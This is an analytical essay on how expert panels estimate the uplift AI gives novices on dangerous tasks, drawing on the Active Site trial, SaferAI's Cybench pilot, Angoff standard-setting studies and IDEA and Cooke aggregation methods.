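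Judges overestimate success on hard items and underestimate it on easy ones. Uncertainty explains both errors, because a judge who can't tell how hard an item is has reason to give an estimate near the middle. The curse of knowledge could explain only the first error, since it would raise estimates for easy items too.

On an examination with a mix of items, the two errors partly cancel when the judges' estimates are added up. A dangerous task that most novices fail may have few easy steps to offset the hard ones, and the whole-task rate is itself near the bottom of the scale. To see how large the error can become, suppose a panel halves the spread of its estimates on the log-odds scale, which test analysts commonly use. The odds of success are p/(1 − p), and halving their logarithm means taking their square root:

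| True success rate | Panel's estimate | Estimate divided by true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 9.1 |
| 3% | 15% | 5.0 |
| 10% | 25% | 2.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 75% | 0.8 |

This panel is exactly right about a task that half of novices complete, but its estimate for a task that 1% complete is nine times the true rate. If AI raises the true rate from 1% to 3%, the panel's estimate rises from 9% to 15%, so the panel overstates the uplift in percentage points (6 instead of 2) and understates it as a ratio (1.6 instead of 3). The virologists' forecasts for the Active Site trial fit this pattern, though bunching alone cannot explain how much uplift they expected.

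Humphry and colleagues, in the 2014 study that Bramley cites, proposed correcting for this by stretching estimates away from 50%, where they assumed judges are unbiased. Bramley finds this assumption fairly plausible but says it needs evidence. The right amount of stretching also depends on the setting, and an organiser can estimate it only from tasks with real results.

The answer scale can add to the problem. On a scale with ten-point steps, like the one Heldsinger's judges used, a panelist who believes that 3% of novices would succeed has to answer 0% or 10%. Asking how many people out of 1,000 would finish is better when success is rare.

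### Multiplying the steps

Small errors in estimates for single steps grow when someone multiplies the estimates together to get a figure for the whole task. If a task has five necessary steps, for example, 50% of the novices who reach each step might succeed at it without AI and 55% with it. A panel that estimates 60% and 65% is ten points too high on both figures at every step, even though it is right that AI adds five points.

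| | Without AI | With AI | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rate at each step | 50% | 55% | 5 | 1.10 |
| Panel's estimate at each step | 60% | 65% | 5 | 1.08 |
| True rate for the whole task | 3.1% | 5.0% | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Panel's estimate for the whole task | 7.8% | 11.6% | 3.8 | 1.5 |

The panel's whole-task rates are more than double the true ones, because each baseline estimate is 1.2 times the true value and over five steps that error compounds to about 2.5 (1.2⁵). The percentage-point difference between the rates with and without AI is also doubled. Their ratio is nearly right, because the panel overestimates both rates by almost the same factor, which mostly cancels when one is divided by the other.

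Ratios are this robust only when the panel is right about where AI helps. Suppose the fifth step is decisive, and only 20% of the novices who reach it succeed without AI. The panel estimates that baseline correctly, and its estimates for the other four steps are the same as before.

| What happens at the fifth step | True whole-task rates | True ratio | Panel's whole-task rates | Panel's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
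| AI gives no help, but the panel expects it to raise success to 60% | 1.3% → 1.8% | 1.5 | 2.6% → 10.7% | 4.1 |
| AI raises success to 60%, but the panel expects no help | 1.3% → 5.5% | 4.4 | 2.6% → 3.6% | 1.4 |

A mistake about a single step can make the ratio nearly three times too high or less than a third of its true value. Such mistakes are easy to make. The team that ran the Active Site trial expected AI to help most with assembling DNA, but the LLM group did no better at that step than the internet-only group. A panel's ratio is therefore most trustworthy when AI's expected help is spread over many steps. If most of the expected help comes from one step, the organiser should look for evidence about that step before trusting the ratio.

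The way the organiser divides the task can also change the result. If a panelist answers 70% for any unfamiliar step, multiplying the answers gives a whole-task rate of 34% when the organiser lists three such steps, but under 3% with ten. Multiplying also assumes that every step is necessary and that there is only one route, so it underestimates the rate if novices can get around a step they fail.

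It is therefore worth asking panelists to estimate success for both the individual steps and the whole task, with the whole-task question first so that they don't answer it by multiplying their step estimates. If a panelist says that 20% of novices would finish but the step estimates multiply to 3%, the organiser can ask why. The panelist may be thinking of a route that the list of steps leaves out, or may not have realised how quickly the chance of success falls over several steps.

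### SaferAI's pilot with a cyber benchmark

Questions are even harder to word when they have to connect an AI model's test results to what people could do with the model. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried this in a pilot for SaferAI. They asked experts how likely a cybercrime group was to succeed at one step of a modelled attack on a large company, the development and deployment of malware. The experts were to assume that the group had completed the earlier steps and had access to the AI model's capabilities.

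The test results came from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, each listed with the fastest human team's solving time. Murray and colleagues chose five, with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each, experts estimated the group's chance of success if that were the hardest puzzle its LLM could solve. The organisers gave the experts a baseline of a 25% chance of success without an LLM, which professional forecasters had estimated in another study.

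Of 20 experts invited, 11 accepted and seven provided a full set of estimates in a two-hour online workshop. They worked in two groups and had 15 minutes to read about each puzzle, write down an estimate, discuss it and revise it. Murray and colleagues excluded two experts' responses after follow-up conversations confirmed that both had misread the question. The table shows the average revised estimates of the five experts whose figures were published for every puzzle.

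| Fastest human time | Group A (three experts) | Group B (two experts) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 25.5% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 27.5% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% |

Murray and colleagues conclude that the LLMs of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that models able to solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to between 40% and 65%. The second range is wide largely because the groups disagreed. For the hardest puzzle, Group A's members estimated 70%, 70% and 75%, while both members of Group B estimated 38%. The average of the five estimates is 58%, at least 12 points from any of them.

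The groups disagreed about what success on the benchmark means in practice. Group A reasoned that many cybercrime groups have limited technical skill, so a model that could solve such difficult puzzles would help them a great deal. Group B thought that real malware development involves many connected problems, unlike the isolated puzzles in the benchmark, and that few people know how to use an LLM effectively for such work. More puzzles of the same kind would not settle the disagreement. Murray and colleagues recommend uplift studies and other tests closer to the real activity.

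With only five experts, it is impossible to tell whether the groups began with different views or developed them through discussion. Before the first discussion, most members of both groups gave estimates between 25% and 35%, but that puzzle was the easiest and left little to disagree about.

Some participants also felt a pull to raise their estimate with each new puzzle because the puzzles got progressively harder. Some increase is logical, since a more capable model should not make the attackers less likely to succeed. But panelists may raise each estimate by a comfortable amount without considering how much the extra capability would help. Group A's average did fall slightly at the third puzzle, which one member considered more tedious than creative. According to the National Academies, the order of the questions made no significant difference in the 1992 school panels, but those panelists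 were not judging a series of increasingly capable models. An organiser can check for an order effect by giving the puzzles to different panelists in different orders and comparing the results.

Supplying the baseline kept the discussion on the effect of the LLM, but it also meant that the pilot could not reveal disagreement about how well attackers do without one. The virologists and the superforecasters differed most on that question in the Active Site forecasts. One expert also used the 25% baseline to infer the attackers' skills, reasoning that a group with that chance of success probably already had the skills that the easiest puzzle tests. If the supplied figure is wrong, panelists may therefore misjudge the attackers' skills in addition to starting from the wrong number.

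### A question rewritten

The experts in the pilot wanted to know how strong the company's defences were, how long the attackers had and how good the attackers were at using LLMs. They also asked whether the model could solve the puzzle every time or only once, whether it needed several attempts, and whether the puzzle was typical of those that took people the same time to solve. Several had based their answers on slightly different assumptions.

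A question about novices with the same weaknesses might read:

> How likely is a novice to succeed in writing the program, if this is the hardest puzzle the AI can solve?

A better version would be:

> Suppose 100 people who fit the attached description have just finished step 2. Each has 60 hours over the next six weeks to finish step 3, and can make as many attempts as time allows. A person has finished when an independent assessor confirms that the program works on the attached test network with the listed defences switched on. (a) The 100 people can search the web but cannot use a language model. How many finish? (b) The same 100 people can also use the named model, with its public safeguards. The model solves at least nine in ten puzzles like the attached examples on its first attempt. How many finish? For each answer, give the lowest and highest numbers you find plausible, then your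 best guess and your main reason for it.

The new version asks experts for the baseline instead of supplying it, and their two answers give both the difference and the ratio. Because the question starts with people who have finished step 2, the answer can validly be multiplied by those for other steps. Several example puzzles with a stated success rate are a better guide to what the model can do than a single "hardest" puzzle, which might be unusual or solved by luck. The experts' reasons would reveal a split like the one between Groups A and B even if their numbers happened to agree.

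Before the full panel sees the question, the organiser should have two or three people answer it and explain in their own words what they think it means. In SaferAI's pilot, the misreadings were confirmed only after the workshop, when the two experts could no longer revise their answers.

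## Showing panelists how people actually performed

A panelist who has never watched a novice attempt the task will find even a well-worded question hard to answer. Examination boards face the same difficulty with judges who can't picture the borderline candidate. Many give the judges performance data, usually the percentage of real candidates who answered each item correctly. The judges first make estimates without the figures, then see them, discuss the items and revise their estimates.

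### Discussion with and without data

Panelists normally see performance data and discuss their estimates in the same meeting, which makes it hard to tell which of the two helps. An experiment with a British certificate for fitness instructors separated them. Seven judges, working at home, first estimated how borderline candidates would do on every item of two multiple-choice tests. They then met to discuss the 27 items of Test 1 and revised their estimates. At a second meeting an hour later, they discussed the 28 items of Test 2 and also saw how all the candidates had done on each item.

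| | Test 1: discussion only | Test 2: discussion and data |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates changed, per judge | 5.1 | 11.3 |
| Correlation with borderline candidates' results | 0.23 → 0.19 | 0.60 → 0.79 |
| Mean absolute error | No significant change | Fell by 2.6 points |
| Judges' pass mark | 77% → 77% | 71% → 69% |
| Borderline candidates' average score | 66% | 63% |

Discussion alone did not improve the estimates. With performance data, the judges changed twice as many estimates, ordered the items better and made smaller errors. They still overestimated how borderline candidates would perform, by about six points on average. The average for all candidates on Test 2 was only 57%, so the judges had not simply copied the figures.

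One small panel judged two different tests, and even before either meeting the judges had ranked the items of Test 2 much more accurately than those of Test 1. The first discussion may also have influenced the second. A more basic problem is that the 46 borderline candidates on Test 2 were among the 117 people whose results the judges saw. Moving estimates towards those results would therefore tend to bring them closer to the borderline group's performance, even if the judges did not understand why an item was hard. The experiment is good evidence that showing judges performance data improves their estimates for the items the data cover, but it did not test whether the judges would have done better on a new item.

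Other research also suggests that seeing performance data improves judges' estimates more than discussion does. Peabody (2014), *Effects of Item-Level Feedback on the Ratings Provided by Judges*, reviews studies of medical examinations in which discussion made judges agree more with one another, but the correlation between their estimates and actual difficulty rose only after they saw performance data. In two other studies it reviews, separate groups of judges agreed with each other more closely than either group agreed with the candidates' results. Experts seem to share some mistaken ideas about what is hard, so agreement within an uplift panel is weak evidence that its estimates are right.

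### When the data are false

A judge who uses data well should give less weight to figures that are wrong. *Judges' Use of Examinee Performance Data in an Angoff Standard-Setting Exercise* (Clauser, Mee and Baldwin, 2009) tested this with judges for a medical licensing examination. In each of two studies, the judges saw accurate data for some items and altered data for others. According to Peabody, the first study altered the data for about half the items by 0.5 to 1.5 standard deviations, which changed the success rates only slightly. The second gave half the items the results of some other item. In both studies, the judges changed their estimates substantially whether or not the data were accurate.

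Suppose a judge estimates that 60% of borderline candidates get an item right, when 40% do, and always moves halfway towards whatever figure the organiser shows. Accurate data would lower the estimate to 50%, cutting the error from 20 percentage points to 10. A false figure of 80% would raise the estimate to 70%, increasing the error to 30 points. A judge like this improves only if the organiser supplies good data.

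Warning panelists about errors in the data can make them more sceptical without making them better at spotting the errors. In *The Impact of Process Instructions on Judges' Use of Examinee Performance Data*, Mee, Clauser and Margolis (2013) told three panels that some of the performance figures were wrong, without saying which. The judges relied on the data less than earlier panels had, but they still changed their estimates about as much in response to wrong figures as to correct ones. Telling an uplift panel to treat a trial's results with caution may likewise lead it to discount good evidence along with bad.

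A mistake in an exercise that Peabody analysed provides a partial counterexample. The 46 doctors worked online and alone. For each of 120 questions, they gave their own answer, estimated the percentage of borderline candidates who would get it right, and then saw the correct answer and a calculated percentage. The calculated percentages were accidentally reversed, so a question that most borderline candidates would get right looked like one that most would get wrong. For the first question, the doctors saw 7% instead of 93%.

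Six doctors followed the false figures closely, finishing with correlations between 0.65 and 0.94. Peabody's conclusion that the others ignored them almost entirely seems too generous, since 36 of the 46 raised their correlation with the false figures by at least 0.1. The average correlation rose from −0.10 to 0.21, a modest shift for people who had seen 120 wrong answers, which suggests that experts resist data that contradict what they know. The doctors also changed their estimates slightly more on questions they had answered incorrectly (6.7 points on average, compared with 5.5), where they had less reason to trust themselves.

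Misleading data on uplift will rarely be this absurd. A panel is more likely to see a plausible figure from a real study that used an older model, a longer time limit or better-trained participants.

### What data do to a panel's overall answer

When judges revise their ratings of single items after seeing performance data, the changes often don't cancel out, so the pass mark moves too. In *The Impact of Examinee Performance Information on Judges' Cut Scores*, Margolis and Clauser (2014) compared pass marks before and after judges saw such data in 18 panels for three medical licensing examinations. The pass mark changed significantly in every panel, and in most the change made a real difference to how many candidates would fail. Disagreement among the judges generally fell.

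Margolis (2011), in *The Impact of Examinee Performance Information on Judges' Cut Scores*, a dissertation that also covers 18 panels, found no consistent direction in the changes and took this as a sign that judges were not merely matching their estimates to the data. This inference is weak because if some panels start too high and others too low, panels that simply copy the data will also move in both directions. The fall in disagreement is also weak evidence of accuracy, because judges who all move towards the same figure end up closer together even when that figure is wrong.

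Less detailed data may have less effect. In one set of exercises with 161 judges, knowing the overall pass and fail rates did not consistently raise or lower the average pass mark, though judges who had set extreme pass marks tended to move them towards the middle.

In one hospital's exercise, seeing trainees' results barely changed the pass mark that a panel set. In *Effect of Trainee Performance Data on Standard-Setting Judgments*, Prenner, McGaghie and colleagues asked 12 senior doctors to set a pass mark for a 35-question test on reading heart monitors. The pass mark was 86.2% before the doctors saw how trainees had done and 86.9% afterwards. Both marks required 31 correct answers, even though 28 of 30 residents and all 14 cardiology fellows would have failed by that standard.

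This was because the judges had to imagine a trainee who was well prepared to work safely, and the poor results of doctors without special training had little bearing on that. If every doctor needs to recognise a dangerous heart rhythm, it doesn't matter that half of them currently can't. The data still influenced estimates for individual questions. Trainees had averaged 49.5% on the four questions where estimates fell most and 97.5% on the four where estimates rose most.

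An uplift panel has to predict what novices would do, so performance data should affect its answers much more. The hospital study is therefore no reason to withhold the data, but it does suggest that if a panelist sees that 20% of comparable novices managed a step and keeps an estimate of 90%, the organiser should ask why. The panelist may know of a relevant difference between the two groups of novices, or may be describing what a novice ought to manage.

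### A fatal flaw or a proper use of evidence

Specialists disagree about whether judges' need for performance data undermines the Angoff procedure. According to Clauser and colleagues, some consider it a fatal flaw. Others think it is appropriate for experts to combine data with their own judgment, but worry that they will rely on the data too heavily.

Critics argue that an expert who can't estimate an item's difficulty until someone supplies it has contributed nothing to the estimate. Defenders can reply that experts in every field use evidence, just as doctors look at test results before making a diagnosis. When the 1993 report for the National Academy of Education called the procedure fundamentally flawed, several researchers sharply criticized the report's methods and its reading of earlier studies.

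The defenders have the better argument about examinations, because even judges who know exactly how hard every item is must still decide how much competence is enough. The critics' point is harder to answer when panels estimate uplift. Once a trial has measured how often the relevant novices succeed with the relevant model, nobody needs a panel to estimate that rate. A panel is useful only if its members can apply what they learn from measured tasks to unmeasured ones. The experiments with performance data do not test whether panelists can do this, because the judges revised their estimates for the same items that the data described.

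### Training for tasks without results

*An Alternative Way of Estimating Test Item Statistics for Test Development* (Quek, 1989) tested judges on new items in an experiment in Malaysia. Thirty experienced chemistry teachers were randomly assigned to two groups of 15. They all estimated what percentage of students would correctly answer each of 80 questions from past national examinations. While they worked, both groups could consult ten anchor items, questions whose real success rates they knew.

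One group first trained for two days. The teachers learned about common errors of judgment, including giving estimates too close to the middle of the scale. They studied the anchor items and listed what makes a question hard. They then practised on 25 questions, split into four sets. After each set, they compared their estimates with the real figures, the most accurate teachers explained how they had reached theirs, and the group refined its list.

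The training improved accuracy by 0.53 standard deviations, which Quek considers a reasonably large effect. The effect looks smaller in percentage points, with trained teachers off by about 11 points per question on average and untrained teachers by about 13. Quek had statistically corrected every teacher's estimates using ten more questions with known results, hidden among the rest, so both figures make the teachers' unaided judgment look more accurate than it was.

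Quek also compared the teachers with a field trial, in which students try the questions before the real examination. Together, the ten most accurate trained teachers did not differ significantly from the field trial and reached about 91% of its accuracy, compared with 78% for untrained teachers. But Quek chose those ten by their accuracy on the same 80 questions, so they look more accurate than they would on new questions.

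The experiment can't show which part of the training worked. Iyioke (2013) compared two ways of training Angoff judges and found that instruction and practice were more effective than feedback in both. The pass marks were too high in the rounds with feedback. A course like Quek's also doesn't always succeed. In an earlier American study that Quek reviews, four professional test developers agreed very closely with one another after training, but their estimates were not accurate enough to replace a field trial.

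Anchor items, whose real difficulty panelists are told, have a mixed record on their own. Quek describes a 1952 experiment in which eight doctoral students estimated the difficulty of 150 arithmetic questions. Four of them knew the real difficulty of 30 of the questions but were no more accurate than the other four. A year later, experienced mathematics teachers underestimated the difficulty of questions by much less when they knew the real difficulty of some of them. Quek suggests that people may need experience with the students being tested to make use of anchors, but the first experiment had only four judges in each condition and could easily have missed a benefit. Hoffman tested a rating scale marked with items of known difficulty, and the resulting ratings correlated with real difficulty no more strongly than those of many ordinary panels.

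Warning panelists about biases has the least support. Warnings did not reduce the curse of knowledge in earlier experiments. The teachers in Quek's study were told during training that estimates tend to drift towards the middle of the scale, but they were still least accurate on easy questions, whose success rates lie far from the middle. A briefing on biases is easy to give, but there is little reason to expect it to correct anyone's estimates.

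So practice with known results can improve estimates for new items, but only slightly, even when the new items closely resemble the old ones. Quek's teachers were judging familiar questions for the kind of students they taught. An uplift panel has to extrapolate much further, from a harmless laboratory exercise to a dangerous task, so the gain may be smaller.

A few practice tasks are still worth including. The Active Site trial provides several that are safe to discuss. An organiser could describe the participants and the rules, ask what percentage of the internet-only group kept cells alive, reveal that it was 55%, and then ask about assembling DNA, which only 18% managed. A panelist who guessed 50% for the second task would learn within minutes that they had overestimated beginners on that task. The exercise is useless for panelists who have read the results, so organisers should first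 ask who has read them and keep some less familiar tasks in reserve.

### What forecasters did with the trial's result

Three months after their first survey, Parry and colleagues told the forecasters how the Active Site trial had turned out, showed them one another's forecasts, and surveyed them again. Of the original 77 forecasters, 65 took part. For one question, they predicted the results of repeating the trial in 2026 with the same design, tasks and number of participants but newer models. The median forecast was that 7% of the LLM group would complete all three core tasks, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%. For a repeat in 2030, the median was 11%, and the middle half ran from 8% to 15%.

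The 2026 forecast is very close to the 5.2% that the forecasters had just seen. They were clearly right to move some way toward it. The trial had ruled out their median of 27% for the 2025 models, and being that wrong about novices was a good reason to move a long way. They also expected newer models to do somewhat better, so they were not just repeating the figure.

But the trial gives little reason for such close agreement on 7%. The internet-only group's success rate was 6.6%. In Hong and colleagues' pooled model, LLMs multiplied success on the core tasks by an estimated 1.32, which suggests a rate of 8.7% with the 2025 models, before any allowance for better ones. The interval for that factor is 0.69 to 2.35, so the rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 16%, even if the baseline were known exactly. People who worked from this evidence and then considered another year of AI progress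 should have disagreed more.

Chance would also make the result of a repeat of the study hard to predict. With 77 people in the LLM group, five successes give 6.5% and six give 7.8%, so exactly five is the only result between 6% and 7.5%. If the true rate were exactly 7%, the measured rate would fall in that range about 18% of the time. A risk modeller would be seriously mistaken to treat the range as the panel's uncertainty, because it shows only how much the forecasters' best guesses differed, and each forecaster may have been much less certain.

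The forecasters probably both learned something general and anchored on a figure they were shown. They learned that novices find this work much harder than expected, which should carry over to other laboratory tasks. The narrow range of their forecasts suggests anchoring. Because they saw the result and each other's forecasts together, we can't tell which of the two narrowed the range. Showing half of them only the result would have separated the effects. Parry and colleagues wonder whether the results of a repeat study would exceed the forecasts, as models' benchmark scores have exceeded most forecasters' expectations.

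The result had less effect on the forecasters' views of risk. They had estimated the chance that in 2028 a human-caused outbreak, accidental or deliberate, would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 forecasters, 26 lowered their estimates after learning the result, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people whose earlier forecasts had been most accurate, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

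A small change is defensible, because an outbreak depends on much more than whether novices can do laboratory work. But the forecasters' answers to hypothetical questions are harder to reconcile with a small change. When they imagined a repeat of the trial in which 25% of the LLM group and 5% of the internet-only group succeeded, their median estimate of the risk was 0.7%. Before they knew the trial's result, their median forecast was that 27% of the LLM group would succeed, yet their median estimate of the risk was only 0.3%. The cases differ in the baseline and in the year of the trial, and medians can hide what individuals think. Still, people seem to respond more strongly to a success rate when a question states it than when they merely expect it. An organiser should therefore be wary of using such conditional answers in a risk model as if they showed how the panel's beliefs would really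 change.

### Which results to show

The success rate without AI probably goes out of date slowly. Untrained people's manual skill, patience and knowledge of biology change little from year to year, so a baseline measured in 2025 should remain a good starting point for some time. It will eventually need updating because search engines now include AI answers. Success rates with AI can go out of date within months. METR first estimated that AI slowed software developers down by 19%. After about a year of new tools, it estimated an 18% speed-up for the developers who returned, though it considers the second figure unreliable.

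Panelists should therefore give more weight to a measured baseline than to an old result with AI. If the panel's estimate and the trial's result are independent and neither is biased, the best weight for the trial's result is

w = s₁² / (s₁² + s₂²),

where s₁ is the typical error in the panel's own estimate and s₂ is the typical gap between the trial's result and the rate the panel wants to know. That gap includes both chance and any difference in tasks, people or models. Here is an invented example:

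| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Panel's first estimate | 40% | 40% |
| Result of an older trial | 10% | 10% |
| Typical error of the panel (s₁) | 15 points | 15 points |
| Typical gap for the trial's result (s₂) | 5 points | 20 points |
| Weight on the trial's result | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Revised estimate | 13% | 29% |

Together, the revised estimates imply an uplift of 16 points, although each looks sensible on its own, the panel expected no uplift, and the trial found none. This happens because the panel overrated novices, and the calculation corrects nearly all of that error in the first column but only about a third of it in the second. Panelists who revise the two rates separately by intuition could also correct them unevenly.

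It is safer to settle the baseline first. Panelists see the measured success rate without AI, revise their own estimates of it, and then estimate how much the new model would add for novices who succeed that rarely without AI. At this second step, the older trial's result with AI is still useful evidence about the size of the effect. Panelists should see it with the trial's date, the models used, the safeguards and the interval around the result, so that they don't treat 4 successes out of 77 as a precise rate.

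Reasons for failure may be more useful than the success rate. In one of the studies Peabody reviews, judges who saw only which wrong answers candidates had chosen gave estimates that stayed further from the data than those of judges who also saw success rates. An uplift panel could likewise start with the errors, without the success rates. A panelist who knows that the models in the Active Site trial often got the materials for assembling DNA wrong can ask whether the new model still does, which the 16% success rate alone does not help answer.

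Where results exist for several generations of models, panelists should see all of them. Prenner and colleagues describe a study at their hospital in which judges substantially raised a pass mark after seeing that trainees' scores had improved over the years. An earlier panel that saw only a single set of results barely changed its judgments. A series of results also makes it harder for all the panelists to settle on the latest figure.

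Panelists should write down their estimates of both rates before they see any results, and the organiser should publish these first estimates beside the revised ones. If the estimates started at 10%, 30% and 60% and all ended near 7%, readers can see that the agreement came from the figure panelists had seen.

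## Running the discussion and combining the estimates

Panelists who read the same question and see the same data will still give different answers, so the organiser has to decide how they should share their reasoning and how to combine their answers into one estimate.

In the Delphi method, panelists fill in a questionnaire privately, a facilitator shows them the group's answers without names, and they fill it in again, sometimes several times. They never talk to one another directly. The method originally aimed for consensus. SaferAI uses a modified Delphi called IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), in which panelists still answer privately but debate the question between rounds and don't have to agree.

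### IDEA step by step

Hemming, Burgman and colleagues describe the procedure in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*. They suggest recruiting 10 to 20 people, who begin by researching the question alone. Each person then answers four questions in a fixed order. For a task that 100 novices attempt without AI, the questions would be:

1. What is the lowest plausible number who would finish?
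2. What is the highest plausible number?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true number lies between your lowest and highest?

The panelist then answers the same four questions for novices with AI. Panelists give the bounds first because people who start with a best guess tend to anchor on it. IDEA leaves out the fourth question for single events, such as whether an attack will happen this year, because people find it hard to say how sure they are of a probability. Asking "how many of 100" avoids that difficulty.

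Panelists will choose different confidence levels, so the organiser rescales every range to the same level, usually 80% or 90%. If B is the best guess, L and U are the bounds, C is the stated confidence and S is the chosen level, then

lower bound = B − (B − L) × S/C

upper bound = B + (U − B) × S/C.

Suppose a panelist's best guess is 10, with bounds of 5 and 30 and a confidence of 60%. Rescaled to 80%, the range runs from 3.3 to 36.7. Asking everyone for an 80% range would be simpler, but Speirs-Bridge and colleagues found that people were less overconfident when they chose their own confidence level and an analyst rescaled the range afterwards.

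Next, the panel sees a chart of everyone's ranges under code names. The facilitator picks out contrasting answers and asks what could make the true figure that high or that low. Everyone then answers again in private, and the organiser combines these second answers mathematically.

In an example from the guide, a group estimated the density of starfish on a reef. All but one member answered 0.5 or less, but the remaining answer was so high that the mean was 10.16. After the discussion, three people revised their answers and the mean fell to 0.32, closer to the measured density of 0.14. The discussion worked well here, but the median would have been no higher than 0.5 even before it. Reporting the median therefore protects a panel from an extreme error that nobody catches.

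### Whether discussion improves accuracy

The starfish question came from a larger test of the procedure, which Hemming, Walshe and colleagues report in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*. They randomly assigned 76 people to eight groups and asked them to predict measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, such as starfish numbers and river flow. The researchers could later check 13 of the predictions.

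When individuals revised a best guess, they typically made it more accurate about two-thirds of the time. The groups' averages improved in only 52% of revisions, with a 95% interval from 44% to 60%, so they could have been as likely to get worse as better. The groups' 80% ranges improved more clearly, containing the true value 69% of the time before discussion and 77% afterwards.

Pooling estimates improved accuracy more than discussing them did. Before any discussion, most groups' averages were already at least as accurate as the median individual. The organisers could not have done as well by picking the right individual, because neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy.

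In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, Burgman and colleagues tested IDEA on forecasts of political, economic and military events. Over four years, 150 participants answered at least some of 155 questions. Most people who changed their forecasts after discussion moved them towards the actual outcome. Participants who commented more and shared more sources were more accurate, although diligence may explain both their participation and their accuracy. Participants became more confident after discussion, but the more confident ones were not reliably more accurate.

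Neither study had a control group that revised its answers without a discussion, so some of the improvement may have come simply from reconsidering. The British fitness examiners, who discussed test items without performance data, did not improve. Discussion should help most when someone has misread the question or knows a fact that the others lack, but a panel of specialists may include no one who knows how novices perform.

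The evidence on Delphi is mixed too. Hanea and colleagues cite reviews in which panelists' answers converged over several rounds but did not necessarily become more accurate. Improvement seems to depend on giving panelists one another's reasons as well as their numbers. Circulating only a median and a range encourages panelists to move towards the median without learning the reasons behind it.

### Shared error and scattered error

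Averaging cancels errors that differ from person to person, but not one that the whole panel shares, such as the curse of expertise. Here are two invented panels of ten, each estimating a success rate that is really 10%:

| | Ten estimates (%) | Average | Error of the average (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel 1 | 22, 25, 26, 28, 29, 31, 32, 34, 35, 38 | 30 | +20 |
| Panel 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 12, 15, 24, 40 | 11 | +1 |

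Everyone on Panel 1 overrates novices by 12 to 28 points. Averaging their estimates removes the small differences between members but leaves their shared error of 20 points. Panel 2's members disagree far more, but some overrate novices and others underrate them, so their errors almost cancel in the average.

If b is the shared error, σ is the typical size of the scattered errors and n is the number of panelists, the typical error of the average is

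√(b² + σ²/n),

provided that the scattered errors are independent. For Panel 1, b is 20 and σ is about 5, so one panelist would typically be off by 20.6 points, ten by 20.1 and a thousand by 20.0.

Panel 1 would probably look more trustworthy to anyone who did not know the true rate. An analyst who treated its answers as independent measurements would calculate a 95% interval of 26.5% to 33.5%, far from the true rate of 10%. Discussion could make the panel seem even more certain of the same wrong answer. If everyone moved halfway towards the average, the estimates would narrow to a range of 26% to 34%.

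Agreement among ten virologists is weak evidence that they are right about novices, because they may all be drawing on the same experience of finding the work easy. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if each had separately watched many beginners.

In the reef study, Hemming and colleagues pooled the estimates of all 58 people who had completed both rounds. The pooled estimates were no more accurate than those of an average group of five to nine. If people's errors had been independent, a pool about eight times as large should have cut the error by nearly two-thirds. The most likely explanation is that much of the remaining error was common to all the groups.

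### Combining ranges

Organisers often combine ranges by averaging the lower bounds and upper bounds separately. Hemming and colleagues recommend this in their guide because it is quick and panelists understand it, though they acknowledge studies in which it performed poorly.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, call averaging the ends of panelists' ranges a severe mistake. If one panelist gives a 90% range of 2% to 6% and another gives 30% to 40%, averaging the ends gives 16% to 23%, which both panelists think is almost certainly wrong. The averaged range is also narrow, so it hides how much they disagree.

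The alternative is to combine the panelists' whole probability distributions. A computer picks a panelist at random, draws a value from that panelist's distribution, and repeats this thousands of times. In the example, about half the draws would come from each panelist, and the combined range would stretch from about 2% to about 40%. That range is inconveniently wide, but it accurately reflects what the panel believes.

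Combining distributions also gives more accurate single estimates. Across 49 studies, Cooke and colleagues found that the average of the experts' medians was typically off by 1.46 times as much as the median of their combined distribution. In one of those studies, 48 experts estimated how many samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The experts' medians averaged 533, but the median of their combined distribution was close to 200.

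### Cooke's classical model

None of these methods can detect an error that the whole panel shares, because they compare panelists only with one another. Roger Cooke's classical model also tests panelists on seed questions, whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn. The organiser then gives more weight to the estimates of panelists who did well on the seed questions.

For each question, panelists give a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. A panelist whose 5th percentile is 3% thinks there is a one-in-twenty chance that the true figure is below 3%. The three percentiles divide the possible answers into four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values.

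The calibration score measures how well a panelist's record fits that pattern. If sᵢ is the share of true values in each bin, pᵢ is the expected share and N is the number of seed questions, the organiser calculates

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The score is the resulting p-value, which is roughly the probability that a panelist with accurate percentiles would do at least this badly by chance. The information score measures how concentrated the panelist's distributions are compared with a broad background range. A panelist's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and the organiser can exclude anyone whose calibration score is below a chosen cut-off.

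Suppose three panelists answer ten seed questions about how many novices succeed at various tasks. The information scores are invented, and the calibration scores follow from the counts.

| | True values in the four bins, lowest to highest | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panelist A | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 0.68 | 0.4 | 0.27 | 53% |
| Panelist B | 2, 5, 3, 0 | 0.24 | 1.0 | 0.24 | 47% |
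| Panelist C | 6, 3, 1, 0 | 0.00002 | 2.0 | 0.00004 | 0% |

Panelist C gives the narrowest ranges, but six of the ten true rates were below C's 5th percentile, which is what we would expect if C consistently overrated novices. C gets almost no weight despite the narrow ranges, because calibration scores vary by factors of thousands and information scores vary much less.

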